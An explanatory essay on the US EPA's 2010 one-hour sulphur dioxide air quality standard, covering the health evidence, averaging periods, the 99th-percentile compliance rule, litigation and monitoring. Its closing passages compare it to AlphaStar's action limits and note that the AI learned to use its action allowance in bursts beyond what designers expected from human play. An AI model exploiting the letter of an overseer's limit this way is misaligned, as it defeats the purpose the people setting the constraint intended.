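Sulphur dioxide is a polluting gas that comes mainly from power stations and factories. In 1971 the United States limited its concentration in outdoor air to 140 parts per billion (ppb) averaged over 24 hours, which a place could exceed once a year, and 30 ppb averaged over a year. In *Primary National Ambient Air Quality Standard for Sulfur Dioxide* (2010), the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) replaced both with a limit of 75 ppb over one hour.

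The main reason was that sulphur dioxide can cause harm within minutes. In experiments, people with asthma breathed it for 5 to 10 minutes while exercising. At 200 to 300 ppb, 5–30% of them had at least a moderate loss of lung function. At 400 to 600 ppb, 20–60% did, often with symptoms such as difficulty breathing. EPA considered the evidence too weak to show whether exposure over weeks or years also causes harm.

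A daily average is a poor measure of exposures this short. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so otherwise clean air could contain 288 × 140 = 40,320 ppb for five minutes and still meet the 24-hour limit of 140 ppb. Real peaks were far lower but still high enough to matter. Between 2003 and 2005, the average concentration across US monitoring sites was 4 ppb, but the highest hourly reading exceeded 700 ppb. Over ten years, the highest five-minute reading exceeded 4,000 ppb.

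EPA had known about these short exposures long before it changed the rule. In 1994 it asked for comments on several ways to deal with them, including a five-minute limit of 600 ppb, but in 1996 it decided against any new limit. It accepted that tens or hundreds of thousands of people with asthma might be harmfully exposed each year, but argued that the peaks were too rare and local to be a broad national problem. The American Lung Association and the Environmental Defense Fund sued. In 1998 a federal appeals court ordered the agency to explain its decision better, since local and infrequent events can still threaten public health.

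Even the new limit averages over an hour, much longer than the exposures in the experiments. An hour contains twelve five-minute periods, so an average of 75 ppb could in principle include five minutes at 12 × 75 = 900 ppb. EPA used measurements and computer models to show that such peaks would be rare. For St. Louis, it estimated that an hourly limit of 75 ppb would protect more than 99% of physically active children with asthma from any five-minute exposure of 400 ppb or more in a year. For exposures of 200 ppb or more, the estimate was at least 97%.

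Health and environmental groups asked for a five-minute limit instead. They argued that start-ups, malfunctions and weather that traps air near the ground can all cause short bursts of pollution. EPA replied that five-minute readings vary so much from year to year that places would keep moving in and out of compliance, disrupting their plans for reducing pollution. The groups answered that the agency had exaggerated this problem and had not shown that it affected what public health required. Some industrial companies wanted a longer period, such as three hours, because it would smooth out high readings.

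EPA's compliance calculation also allows some peaks. EPA takes the highest one-hour reading of each day, finds the 99th percentile of those readings for the year, and averages the result over three years. In most places the 99th percentile is the fourth-highest day's reading, so the three worst days of each year don't count, however high they are. If the fourth-highest readings in three years were 60, 70 and 95 ppb, the average would be 75 and the place would comply, despite the bad third year.

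EPA chose this method partly for stability, but also considered how well different versions would control peaks. A 98th percentile would have ignored more days and controlled five-minute peaks noticeably less well, without being much more stable in most places. Some health groups wanted to allow no hour above the limit. EPA objected that counting violations treats a reading just above the limit the same as one far above it, although higher concentrations harm more people, and more severely.

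With the one-hour limit in place, EPA saw no need to keep the older daily and annual limits. If every hour of a day is at or below 75 ppb, the daily average must be too, which is well under the old limit of 140. The same reasoning doesn't work for the annual limit of 30 ppb, since a place could stay at 75 ppb all year. For that limit, EPA relied on air quality data showing that places meeting the hourly limit would generally have annual averages well below 30.

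AlphaStar's 2019 limit on actions in any five seconds also limited it to 264 actions per minute. A per-minute limit alone would have let it take all 264 actions in about 12 seconds.

Short peaks are expensive to measure, though US law doesn't allow EPA to consider the cost of compliance when it sets this kind of limit. EPA first proposed a network of about 348 monitors. State and local governments objected that this would be a burden and still miss many sources of pollution, and that a large enough network would cost too much. EPA decided to rely mainly on computer models for medium-sized and large sources, and more on monitors for groups of small ones. It reviewed the limit again and kept it in February 2019, according to its web page *Primary National Ambient Air Quality Standard (NAAQS) for Sulfur Dioxide*.

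The main difference from AlphaStar is that a power station has little to gain from releasing its sulphur dioxide in bursts. Most peaks come from the weather or from how the equipment runs, so past measurements are a reasonable guide to five-minute peaks under an hourly limit. DeepMind's measurements of human players did not predict AlphaStar's behaviour well, because it learned to use its allowance in ways those players could not.
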